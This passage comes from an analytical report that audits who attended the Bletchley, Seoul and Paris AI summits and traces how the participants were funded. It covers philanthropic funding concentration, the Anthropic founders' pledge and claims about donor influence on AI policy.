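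The signatories wanted a wide range of experts and the communities most exposed to harm to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". They argued that dealing with present problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

The organisers' comments went further than the letter. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, Connected by Data's version of the press release, quotes Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group as saying that the government "excluded" people experiencing harm and other critical voices. The guest list contradicts part of this. It included two of the letter's named supporters, AI Now and Mozilla, which both openly criticise technology companies. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, was there too.

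The letter's more careful description of involvement as "selective and limited" is better supported. Of the 16 organisations that the TUC names as signatories, only AI Now and Mozilla are on the guest list. Including a few critics is consistent with that description.

Some guests also thought the invitation list was too narrow. Twelve civil society participants, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, signed a statement published in AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*. They said that the summit had invited only "a small subset" of the groups working on AI, and that their own views could not substitute for those of the affected communities. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, who was attending the summit, told Computer Weekly on the first day that future summits should include more trade unions, workers,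 "ordinary people" and voices from the Global South.

The list gives less support to the charge that large technology companies dominated. Companies and trade bodies made up about a third of the guests, and these included start-ups, chipmakers and security firms. The large companies could still have dominated by sending more senior people or attending more important sessions, but a count of organisations cannot show that.

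### The organisers' reply

The organisers' main defence was that the venue was small and the summit needed a tight focus. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would bring together a small number of participants "who have already done thinking in this area". According to Tech Monitor, Clifford planned for places to be "roughly split" between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society.

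If that meant four groups of similar size, civil society fell short of a quarter. It makes up 16% of the list, compared with 32% for companies and trade bodies, 30% for governments and multilateral organisations together, and 21% for academia.

Limited space alone cannot explain the absence of unions, because one more organisation would have added less than 1% to the list. The site was also somewhat adaptable. FCDO Services' *Scaling the summit* reports that workers put up more than ten temporary structures at Bletchley Park, though some may have been for security or catering.

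The summit's narrow focus is a better explanation. Baroness O'Grady, a former head of the TUC, asked in the House of Lords whether the government planned to invite the TUC. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied on 26 October that the summit would concentrate on the most advanced systems and was "not focused on AI’s impact on the labour market" (Parallel Parliament, *Employment*, 2023). He thanked unions for their earlier contributions and said that talks would continue after the summit. He did not say whether the TUC would be invited, but his answer implied that it would not.

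This answer is weak because the summit went beyond that subject. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that one roundtable covered bias and social harms. The roundtable opened with a demonstration in which a model gave less ambitious advice to someone who appeared to be working class. A union would have had a reasonable claim to join that discussion.

The organisers did not apply their focus consistently to companies either. Clifford had said that company guests would be those "building the most powerful models". That describes OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the cybersecurity firm Darktrace, the defence start-up Helsing or the trade association techUK. Some of these guests probably knew useful things about security or how businesses use AI. If the organisers also invited people for their knowledge, they should have published that criterion, so that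 start-ups and unions that missed out could have argued that they met it.

Emran Mian, a senior official in the department responsible, told the committee that reports of groups feeling left out were "probably slightly overdone". He also denied, correctly, that the civil society guests were interested in only one kind of risk. The guest list includes the Center for AI Safety, best known for warning about extinction, and the Algorithmic Justice League. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, signed the participants' statement calling for regulation of present harms. But the MP had asked about organisations that felt left out or had no invitation. Mian's point about risk did not answer that question, and there were still no unions on the list.

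Asked about expertise, Mian said that officials had judged which countries, companies, universities and civil society organisations "should be part of this conversation". This is not a selection criterion, because it doesn't explain why one organisation belongs and another does not.

Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford, offered a broader defence in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* (2023). He argued that critics should not reject the summit for being imperfect, because the alternative was no summit at all. That is a fair reply to anyone who wanted it cancelled, but the letter's signatories wanted a different guest list, and the organisers could have made modest changes without giving up the event.

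The letter was largely right about workers and about civil society's limited role. It did not show that the organisers had kept out every critic, and its text did not claim that they had.

### Seoul and Paris

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) list is much shorter, with 50 bodies: 20 governments (40%), 18 companies (36%), nine from academia and civil society (18%) and three multilateral organisations (6%). It includes both hosts, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Removing them for a fairer comparison with Bletchley would raise the share of academia and civil society only to 19%, about half their share at that summit.

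The categories changed between the two lists. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, was listed under academia and civil society at Bletchley but among the companies in Seoul. If it is counted as a research body, the Seoul list has 17 companies and trade bodies, five academic or research bodies and five civil society organisations. The ratio of business to civil society rose from two to one at Bletchley to more than three to one in Seoul.

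The Seoul list still included no trade union. AI Now and Mozilla were gone, and the Ada Lovelace Institute was the only organisation on the list connected with the critical statement at Bletchley. The hosts had cut the whole category from 46 to nine, so these absences are not evidence that they punished critics. The only non-government bodies from lower-income countries were Chinese.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024) quotes Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute as saying that the lack of unions and civil society at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied". By number, these groups were even less represented in Seoul.

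The Seoul participant list also does not support the claim that the same 28 governments attended both summits, because it omits eight governments from the Bletchley list, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Yet Computer Weekly reports that more than two dozen governments joined the ministerial statement in Seoul. Either the participant list is incomplete or some governments endorsed the statement without being counted as participants, so a list of signatories cannot replace a guest list.

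Paris is harder to audit because Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* names only a small selection of the more than 1,000 participants, including the heads of Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute. Shares based on these names would mostly reflect whom Knott thought worth mentioning. Knott does indicate participants' status, putting ministers' advisers, Nobel laureates and regulators among the "big cheeses" and civil society among the "smaller cheeses".

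### What a list of organisations leaves out

The Bletchley list gives each organisation one line, however many people it sent. The UK later counted about 150 representatives. If that figure leaves out the British hosts and all 120 bodies sent at least one person, there were about 30 more places, and nobody outside government knows who had them. Companies and trade bodies would have made up 25% of representatives if they took none of those places and 45% if they took them all. Civil society's share could have been from 13% to 33%.

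In November 2023, a Member of Parliament asked the UK government for the invitation and attendance lists, and the government pointed to the list of organisations. When asked in Parliament for people's names in January 2024, the government said it would publish a more detailed list "in due course", once it had dealt with data protection rules. It also said the existing list named those who had confirmed before the event, so the list may include some who never arrived, and it leaves out everyone who declined.

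An auditor who looked only at participants' institutions, and not their names, would also have missed two critics. The participants' statement shows that Alondra Nelson, the former White House science official, came from the Institute for Advanced Study, which is better known for mathematics and physics. Chinasa Okolo, who later co-wrote a critique of the summit series, came from Brookings.

Seniority is just as hard to see. The United States sent its commerce secretary, the Netherlands its digital minister and China a vice-minister, but each country gets one line. A company's entry would also be the same whether it sent its chief executive or a junior policy adviser.

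The list does not cover the second day, which had "a separate invite list", as Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. That day ran in two tracks. In one, ministers from all the countries, including China, discussed the scientific report. Sunak chaired the other, for "like-minded" countries and nine developers. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak's track began with a session for governments and international bodies, including the United Nations, before the companies joined.

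The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement names the participants who backed the plan for testing new models:

| | Full list | Safety-testing session |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, including the UK and the EU | 29 | 11 |
| Companies and trade bodies | 38 | 10 |
| Academic and civil society bodies | 44 | None named |
| Governments of lower-income countries | 10 | 0 |

The statement lists Google and Google DeepMind separately, which is why it has ten companies and Clifford had nine. Companies were about a third of the full list but almost half of the participants named in the statement. Their larger share had a practical reason, since companies were asked at the session to open their models to testing by governments they already worked with. Clifford said China was left out because Chinese companies did not serve customers outside China and because of the lack of security cooperation.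 That does not explain why Kenya or Brazil, whose citizens may use the same models, had no part in the session.

Civil society had some presence that day. Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, addressed the leaders and company executives. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she called herself "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". The letter's complaint about corporate dominance is therefore more convincing for this session than for the summit as a whole.

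An auditor can get some of the missing information through freedom of information requests. In September 2024 someone sent one about a British AI safety conference in San Francisco, which was also by invitation only. The request covered the criteria for choosing guests, public money for their travel and the budget, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024). The department released part of the information. The requester replied that the department had described a second group of invitees without giving the criteria for choosing them, and it released more in October. Such requests work best when they ask separately for the criteria, the organisations invited, those that declined, the number of people each one sent and the sessions they could enter.

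## Tracing who pays for the participants

An auditor with a spreadsheet of guests can add each organisation's main funder and the share of the organisation's income that this funder supplied in the year of the summit. This takes longer than counting names, because money often passes through several bodies before it reaches a participant, and some participants publish little about their funding.

### Finding the main funder

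The work is easiest in this order:

1. Find the organisation's annual report or accounts for the summit year and record its total income.
2. Look there, and in its own list of donors, for the largest source. Record the amount and work out the share.
3. Search the records of likely funders for anything the organisation left out. Include companies and governments as well as foundations.
4. Mark each sum as core funding, which the organisation can spend as it likes, or as a project grant for a particular piece of work.
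5. Write "not determined" wherever the records leave the question open. Write "none" only if full accounts rule a funder out.

The accounts come first because a grant database gives the size of a grant but not the recipient's total income. A $500,000 grant is half the income of a charity that raises $1 million a year, but a tiny fraction of a large university's.

Core funding needs its own column because losing it threatens salaries and rent, while an organisation that loses a project grant can usually drop the project. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has provided most of the money that Open Philanthropy directs. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $3 million of general support, which is core funding, for the Centre for the Governance of AI in May 2023. It also lists a $78,000 project grant for Stanford University's AI Index in September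 2021, which is far too small for us to infer much about Stanford from it.

Some grants fall between the two types and could fairly be called "discretionary". Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation $2.5 million for RAND's president to spend at his discretion. RAND as a whole could not rely on this money for its running costs, but Open Philanthropy had not tied it to one study.

Grants that last several years should be divided by year. In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years for a Carnegie Endowment project on international AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2022)*, a copy of the grant record. The auditor should enter about $299,000 for each year. Grants made after the summit do not count. For example, Good Ventures records a grant to the University of Oxford for a cybersecurity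 project in November 2024, a year after the Bletchley summit.

Many mistakes in tracing funding come from names. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so a search for one name may miss grants listed under the other. Unrelated groups can also have similar names. Open Philanthropy once funded a debate camp called the Apollo Fellowship, which a careless auditor could confuse with Apollo Research, the AI testing group that attended the Bletchley summit.

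Funding is harder to trace when it passes through an intermediary. In May 2023 Good Ventures gave $3.37 million to Effective Altruism Funds, partly for it to pass on as smaller grants. A recipient might honestly name Effective Altruism Funds as its donor without knowing where the money came from. Donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that a separate organisation runs for donors, can hide the original giver in the same way. The spreadsheet should therefore have one column for the body that made the payment and another for the original source. It should also include support in the form of free computing time and access to models, if anyone has put a value on them.

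### Donors concerned with long-term risks

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these donors. It funds work on global health, housing and farm animal welfare as well as AI. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving in 2025 at over $1 billion. More than $200 million of that came from other donors, and the rest, roughly four-fifths, came from the couple behind Good Ventures.

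Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Individual grants are large enough to change an organisation's main funder. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Coefficient staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Fewer people now approve each grant, and a typical one needs active sign-off from one person besides the main investigator. This saves applicants time, but gives a few individuals a lot of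 discretion over a field with one dominant funder.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates what the main donors spend on AI safety:

| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 ($m) | 2026, expected ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
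| Macroscopic | Not determined | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| Manifund | Not determined | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | Partly Coefficient Giving | 0 | 4 |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another. The table also leaves out two small funders for which the bulletin has only one annual figure. The bulletin's estimate for Coefficient in 2025 is about $50 million higher than Coefficient's own, probably because the two cover different programmes.

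Smaller donors can still matter at a summit. Through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic are offering about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can influence AI. Most grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, and both researchers and people who organise meetings can apply. A grant at the top of that range could easily be a small policy institute's largest source of income.

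### Companies and governments

Technology companies fund participants directly and through foundations, and their founders also give personally. An auditor should link all three kinds of funding to the company but record them in separate columns.

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In October 2026 it announced $50 million for 163 American non-profits, an average of about $307,000 each (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The grants are unrestricted, and recipients can use any company's AI tools or none. But a recipient that spoke at a summit about regulating OpenAI would still have a financial link to the company, which could be important if the recipient's budget were small.

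Anthropic has committed $200 million to study and address AI's effects on the labour market, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. It also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic owns the fund outright, so the fund's grants would count as company money. The company had not announced a timetable for distributing any.

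Governments fund universities, research councils and state testing institutes, and some of these bodies attend summits in their own right, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Technology Innovation Institute did at Bletchley. Institutes that depend on the same government share a main funder, even if different ministries pay them. State funding may be more secure than a foundation grant, but a state institute can find it just as awkward to criticise its funder as a foundation grantee does.

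The three kinds of money sometimes mix. Current AI, a partnership to support AI in the public interest, launched at the Paris summit with $400 million. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) names the French government, the MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, Google and Salesforce among the funders. *11 tech bosses back launch of 'public interest' AI partnership*, an Agence France-Presse report, also lists Germany, Finland, Chile and Nigeria. The partnership hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*.

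An organisation that Current AI supports gets money indirectly from several funders, including a summit host and a company whose products the summits discuss. An auditor who lists only "Current AI" as the funder would leave out both. The auditor also cannot identify the largest funder without knowing how much each one contributed.

### Foundations that back work on present harms

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, plans to spend $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) describes the coalition's aim as reducing developers' control over how AI evolves. Its five subjects are democracy, education, culture, work and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered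 Future for AI*.

The foundations will give most of this money through their own grants on these subjects, but they also contribute to a pooled fund. Cummings (2026), in *10 of the Biggest U.S. Foundations Just Pooled $18 Million*, put the publicly announced pool at just over $18 million in May 2026, with $8 million already awarded to 12 organisations. In September, Humanity AI (2026) opened applications for another $10 million for community-led projects by non-profits in the United States.

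An auditor should therefore record a grant from Ford's own budget under Ford, and one from the pool under Humanity AI. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages the pool, so the recipient's accounts may list that name instead. Treating all ten foundations as one funder would overstate concentration because they have separate boards and endowments. But their agreed priorities make them less independent of each other than ten unconnected donors.

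Coefficient's expected spending on AI safety in 2026 exceeds the $500 million that Humanity AI has committed over five years. The sources do not support using Humanity AI's yearly average to conclude that Coefficient spends ten times as much on long-term risks as others spend on present harms. Humanity AI covers only the United States, and some of its work on education and the arts is about using AI well, not preventing harm. Many other foundations and governments also pay for work on discrimination, surveillance and jobs.

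Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, come closest to defining both sides, distinguishing philanthropy aimed at catastrophic risks from an AI ethics movement concerned with bias, transparency, power and inequality. They put Open Philanthropy's grants for catastrophic risk work at $330 million by 2023 but give no total for AI ethics. They also warn that the distinction misrepresents many of the people and organisations involved, since both groups may work on privacy, misinformation or job losses.

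Coefficient is an example of this overlap. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised $10–30 million from Coefficient for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. Sorting grants by the donor's reputation would misclassify this money.

Critics' totals need the same care. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports an estimate by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher on technology culture, that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI. The estimate is plausible, since adding Coefficient's figures for 2024 and 2025 to the $330 million gives about $850 million from that funder alone. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objects that the money went to hundreds of separate organizations that do not act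 as one. That is a fair point about coordination, but it does not show that the money came from many donors.

*The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative American campaign group Bull Moose Project, is much less useful because neither of the two sums in its total measures spending on AI policy. The first is $37.8 billion in pledges. The second, $5.9 billion, includes $3.9 billion that Coefficient has given to all causes, among them malaria vaccines and animal welfare.

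### Measuring concentration

Economists often measure concentration in a market by squaring each firm's share and adding up the results. The same method works for main funders. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of seats that each funder supports, the index is

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

Squaring the shares gives large ones more weight. Dividing 1 by *H* gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration, which is easier to explain to a minister than *H*.

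At a hypothetical summit with 20 seats for civil society, one funder is the main funder of eight participants, another of four and a third of three. The other five participants each have a different main funder.

| Funder | Seats | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.40 | 0.1600 |
| B | 4 | 0.20 | 0.0400 |
| C | 3 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
| D to H, each | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 20 | 1.00 | 0.2350 |

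The last row adds the 0.0025 five times. Since 1 divided by 0.235 is about 4.3, the eight funders are only as varied as 4.3 funders with equal shares of the participants. The figure would be 1 if all 20 participants had the same main funder and 20 if each had a different one.

Now suppose that funders B and C pass on money from the same donor, which the column for the original source would reveal. Their combined share is 0.35, so *H* rises to 0.295 and the equivalent number of funders falls to 3.4.

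Missing information can matter even more. If the auditor could not identify the main funders of the last five participants, each might have a different main funder, or A might be the main funder of all five. A would then have 13 of the 20 seats, and the equivalent number of funders would be just 2.1. The auditor should report a range of 2.1 to 4.3, because leaving those five participants out would make the result look more certain than it is.

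The measure has two weaknesses. It counts a participant that gets 90% of its income from one source the same as one that gets 25%, so the table should also show how many participants get more than half their income from their main funder. The result also depends on which participants the auditor groups together. A calculation for the whole guest list would mix governments, which fund themselves, with charities, so each kind of participant needs its own figure.

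The same formula can measure how concentrated a field's funding is, using shares of money instead of seats. By the AI safety estimates above, Coefficient provided 74% of the total in 2025, and the equivalent number of funders was about 1.8. For 2026, its expected share is 56% and the equivalent number is 2.6. Coefficient's funding is growing, but funding from others is growing faster. The field is still highly concentrated, so a host inviting several AI safety organisations should expect many of them to have the same main funder unless their accounts show otherwise.

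### The Anthropic founders' pledge

This pattern could soon change. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to philanthropy. Chief executive Dario Amodei described the pledge in a January 2026 essay, and the company repeated it in its October filing to go public. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the founders held about 1.69 billion shares. At the last private price, 80% of those shares were worth about $79 billion.

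In November Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which raised the value of the pledge to $112 billion. That is more than 60 times what all the donors in the AI safety table expect to spend in 2026.

The founders may never give away that much. Canelakes reports that the filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled the amounts, timing or recipients. The pledges' value also depends on the share price, which moved by more than $30 within the first three days of trading.

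Much of the money may go to other causes, and nobody can yet say how much will reach organisations that attend summits. Amodei argued in the January essay that people who become rich from AI should help deal with its economic consequences. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that at least one co-founder planned to donate to an American savings scheme for children.

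If some of it does, the effect on concentration will depend on how the founders give it as well as on the amount. The next table starts from the nine funders' expected spending in 2026 and adds invented sums from the founders:

| Invented scenario | Extra money a year | Equivalent number of equal funders |
|---|---|---|
| The founders give nothing to AI safety | $0 | 2.6 |
| 1% of the pledge a year, through one joint fund | $1.12 billion | 3.4 |
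| The same sum, through Coefficient Giving | $1.12 billion | 1.8 |
| The same sum, from seven independent donors | $1.12 billion | 6.1 |
| 5% of the pledge a year, through one joint fund | $5.6 billion | 1.7 |

A moderate amount of money from a new source would make the field less dependent on Coefficient, but a very large amount through one fund would replace one dominant funder with another. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said at a public discussion in July that he did not expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role", although it might grow a lot. The scenarios suggest he could be right, as long as new donors don't all use the same adviser.

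The figure of 6.1 is too optimistic for a summit that discusses Anthropic. The seven founders all have an interest in the same company, even though they might choose different charities. Giving away shares would not end that interest. Together they control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and each can keep a part in that control after giving away up to 98% of the shares they held when the company went public. A laboratory that tests Anthropic's models with a founder's money should be recorded as linked to Anthropic.

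The largest existing donor, Moskovitz, is connected to Anthropic too, as an early investor. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That reduces the conflict of interest, but a host should still know about the investment when inviting Coefficient's grantees to discuss Anthropic.

Little of the founders' money is likely to affect the Geneva summit in June 2027. Some of their shares may become available around May, but restrictions on the rest could last until November. Anthropic's employees may be able to give sooner. About half take part in a scheme under which the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees had pledged about $23 billion, to which Anthropic would add a further $53 billion. Many employees plan to use, or may use, donor-advised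 funds, which would make their grants harder to trace.

### Who funded the guests at Bletchley

Bletchley shows how far public records can take an auditor. Of the 44 academic and civil society organisations in the recount of the UK government list, at least eight, or 18%, had received money from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures by the end of 2023:

| Organisation | Amount | Date | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
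| Alignment Research Center | $1.5 million | 2022 | Core |
| Carnegie Endowment | $597,717 | March 2022 | Project |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million and $1.9 million | November 2022 and October 2023 | Core |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $3 million | May 2023 | Core |
| Future of Life Institute | $1.2 million | August 2015 | Project |
| RAND Corporation | $103,000 | About 2014 | Project |
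| Stanford University | $78,000 | September 2021 | Project |
| University of Oxford | Not determined | By 2023 | Support for one institute |

The other 36 are "not determined". Some of them probably had grants as well, so eight is a minimum. The University of California, Berkeley, for example, may have benefited from a grant without being the recipient. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $1.1 million to a separate charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, to work with the university's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

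No company funding is confirmed for any of the 44, so all of them are listed as "not determined". This reflects a gap in the evidence and doesn't show that companies fund none of them. A large foundation may publish all its grants in one place, but company money usually has to be traced through each recipient's accounts. An audit that used only the easily found records would make philanthropy look influential and companies look absent. Even for the Partnership on AI, which has corporate founders, the share of 2023 income that came from companies is not determined.

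Several of these eight cases show why a grant does not prove dependence. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*, the $103,000 paid for completing a report on marijuana legalisation. That grant has no bearing on RAND's views about AI, although RAND later received much larger sums. Oxford's support went to the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied extreme risks. The Oxford Internet Institute and the Blavatnik School of Government were also on the guest list, and a grant to the Future of Humanity Institute does not make either of them dependent on the donor.

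Campos and Schiff report that Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, over eight times the $1.2 million from Open Philanthropy that Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction* records for the same year. We can't tell from these gifts who the institute's main funder was in 2023. But Musk's new company, xAI, was on the Bletchley guest list by then, so an auditor who noted only the Open Philanthropy grant would have missed the more interesting connection between the institute and xAI through Musk.

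The three organisations with recent core grants are the most likely to have depended on Open Philanthropy, and the evidence is best for the Center for AI Safety. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* reports that Open Philanthropy gave the centre $1,866,559 that month, enough for about a year of operations. An exit grant is a final payment that gives a recipient time to find other donors, so the centre came to Bletchley with substantial support from Open Philanthropy but little reason to expect more. Even for the centre, the share of income that came from Open Philanthropy has not been determined, so it does not yet meet the definition of a funder-linked organisation.

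Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy, itself a guest, had also given $30 million to OpenAI, a company guest that began as a non-profit. An audit limited to charities and universities would miss this funding.

Funders with other priorities also attended the Bletchley summit, including Mozilla and the Omidyar Group. Both are now linked to Humanity AI, which cannot have affected the summit because it did not exist until 2025. An even-handed audit would search the records of Mozilla, the Omidyar Group, Ford and MacArthur for grants to the same 44 organisations.

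On the present evidence, Open Philanthropy had funded somewhere between 18% and all of the academic and civil society guests at Bletchley. That range is too wide to show whether it had funded most of them or only a few. An auditor who wanted to narrow it should start with the accounts of the small specialist organisations, since a single grant is much more likely to provide most of the income of a small organisation than of a university.

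## Judging whether funding changed what was said

A table of funders shows who paid for the guests, but it is harder to establish whether the money changed what they said. An auditor has to compare what guests said with what they would have said without the funding, which nobody can observe. It is also hard to estimate, because funders tend to choose people who already agree with them.

Funding can change what ministers hear at a summit without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a foundation worried about loss of control over AI supports ten groups that already shared the worry, and all ten raise it at a summit. If only three of them could have afforded to work on the subject without the foundation, ministers hear the argument from ten guests instead of three.

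### What money can change

Money most visibly affects which organisations exist. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that this was almost all of CSET's funding. Without it, the centre would probably have been much smaller, if it had existed at all. To measure this effect across a field, an auditor could follow groups that narrowly missed a grant. If most found money elsewhere, the funder mattered less than its total spending suggests.

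Funders also pay to train people and place them in government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American non-profit, gives people with technical backgrounds about ten weeks of part-time training, then pays them to work for a year or two in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, reports that all the fellows its staff interviewed said Horizon had affected their decision to enter public service. Every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service.

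These results are encouraging for Horizon's donors, but people who apply for such a fellowship usually want to work in government already. Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed a place would show how many fellows would have entered government anyway. Founders Pledge itself considers it too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers with confidence.

Third, funding can affect which questions researchers study. Wei, Ezell and colleagues' *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) quotes an expert who said that academics who rely on companies for computing power may do research that is useful to those companies instead of exploring more freely. A test of this could compare researchers' topics before and after they began working with a company, and compare both with the topics of similar researchers who never did. The second comparison matters because events also change what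 people study. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, for example, many researchers turned to large language models regardless of who funded them.

Funding's effect is hardest to detect when it leads grantees to leave things unsaid. *Philanthropy, Public Funding, and the Future of Academic Freedom* (Dreiling and García-Caro, 2025) describes a "channeling thesis", in which organisations adapt to a donor's priorities to keep their funding. Over time, they become less willing to dissent and start to describe reform in technical or apolitical terms, even if no donor asks them to.

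When funding keeps people from saying something, there are few records of it. Good evidence would be a draft from which someone had cut a criticism, an email giving the funder as the reason for leaving something out, or a grantee who began criticising a funder soon after the grant ended. Without such evidence, there are usually innocent explanations for silence. For example, an institute whose staff are all biologists may never mention police surveillance because it has no opinion on it.

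### London, 2023

Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Some of its members, including several large donors, prioritize preventing human extinction. Laurie Clarke's 2023 Politico article, *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak’s AI Plans*, linked the British government's turn towards existential risk to people close to the movement.

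Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the campaign group The Citizens published a report on the ties of people around the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government body that the group said was driving the summit's agenda. It concentrated on four people:

| Person | Ties that The Citizens reported |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Worked at OpenAI until 2021; advised Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million |
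| Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit | Co-founded an investment company whose backers include two founders of DeepMind |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | Founded Mila, a Montréal institute that received about $10 million from Google |
| David Krueger, AI safety researcher | Received about $2.3 million from funders linked to effective altruism |

Some of these ties are close. Christiano was living with Open Philanthropy's executive director when the foundation made its grant to OpenAI. The Citizens was right to ask how the government had chosen its advisers, and why it had not picked researchers with a different outlook. An official statement of 18 October said that taskforce chair Ian Hogarth and the responsible department had to identify and address any conflicts of interest he might have. The Citizens reasonably asked whether the same applied to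 everyone else.

The report does not identify anything the four people said or decided because of these ties. It mostly describes connections and raises the question of whether they played a role. The ties also differ, since Clifford and Bengio had links to Google or DeepMind money, while Krueger's funding came from philanthropists. The Citizens combines the two by arguing that large companies benefit when attention shifts from their present failings to a distant apocalypse. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the companies caused the shift.

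There are other explanations for the government's turn. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reports that hundreds of scientists and technology executives had signed a one-sentence warning about extinction before Sunak announced the summit in June. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. The warning and the briefing might have led Sunak to want such a summit without any advice from effective altruists.

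The Center for AI Safety organised the letter about six months after receiving a large core grant from Open Philanthropy. The grant probably made the letter easier to organise, but it does not explain why hundreds of people signed, since most of them did not depend on Open Philanthropy for their living.

A government might also have decided to focus on extreme risks first and then hired advisers who studied them. To check this, an auditor would need each adviser's start date, drafts of the summit's objectives from before and after that date, and a list of the other candidates. If the earlier drafts already focused on loss of control, the advisers did not introduce that focus.

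The advisers very likely affected the details of the agenda, since that was their job. The published evidence that donors influenced the agenda through them is weak.

### Washington, 2023

A month after its article about London, Politico reported on a network in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises the findings. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to help with AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

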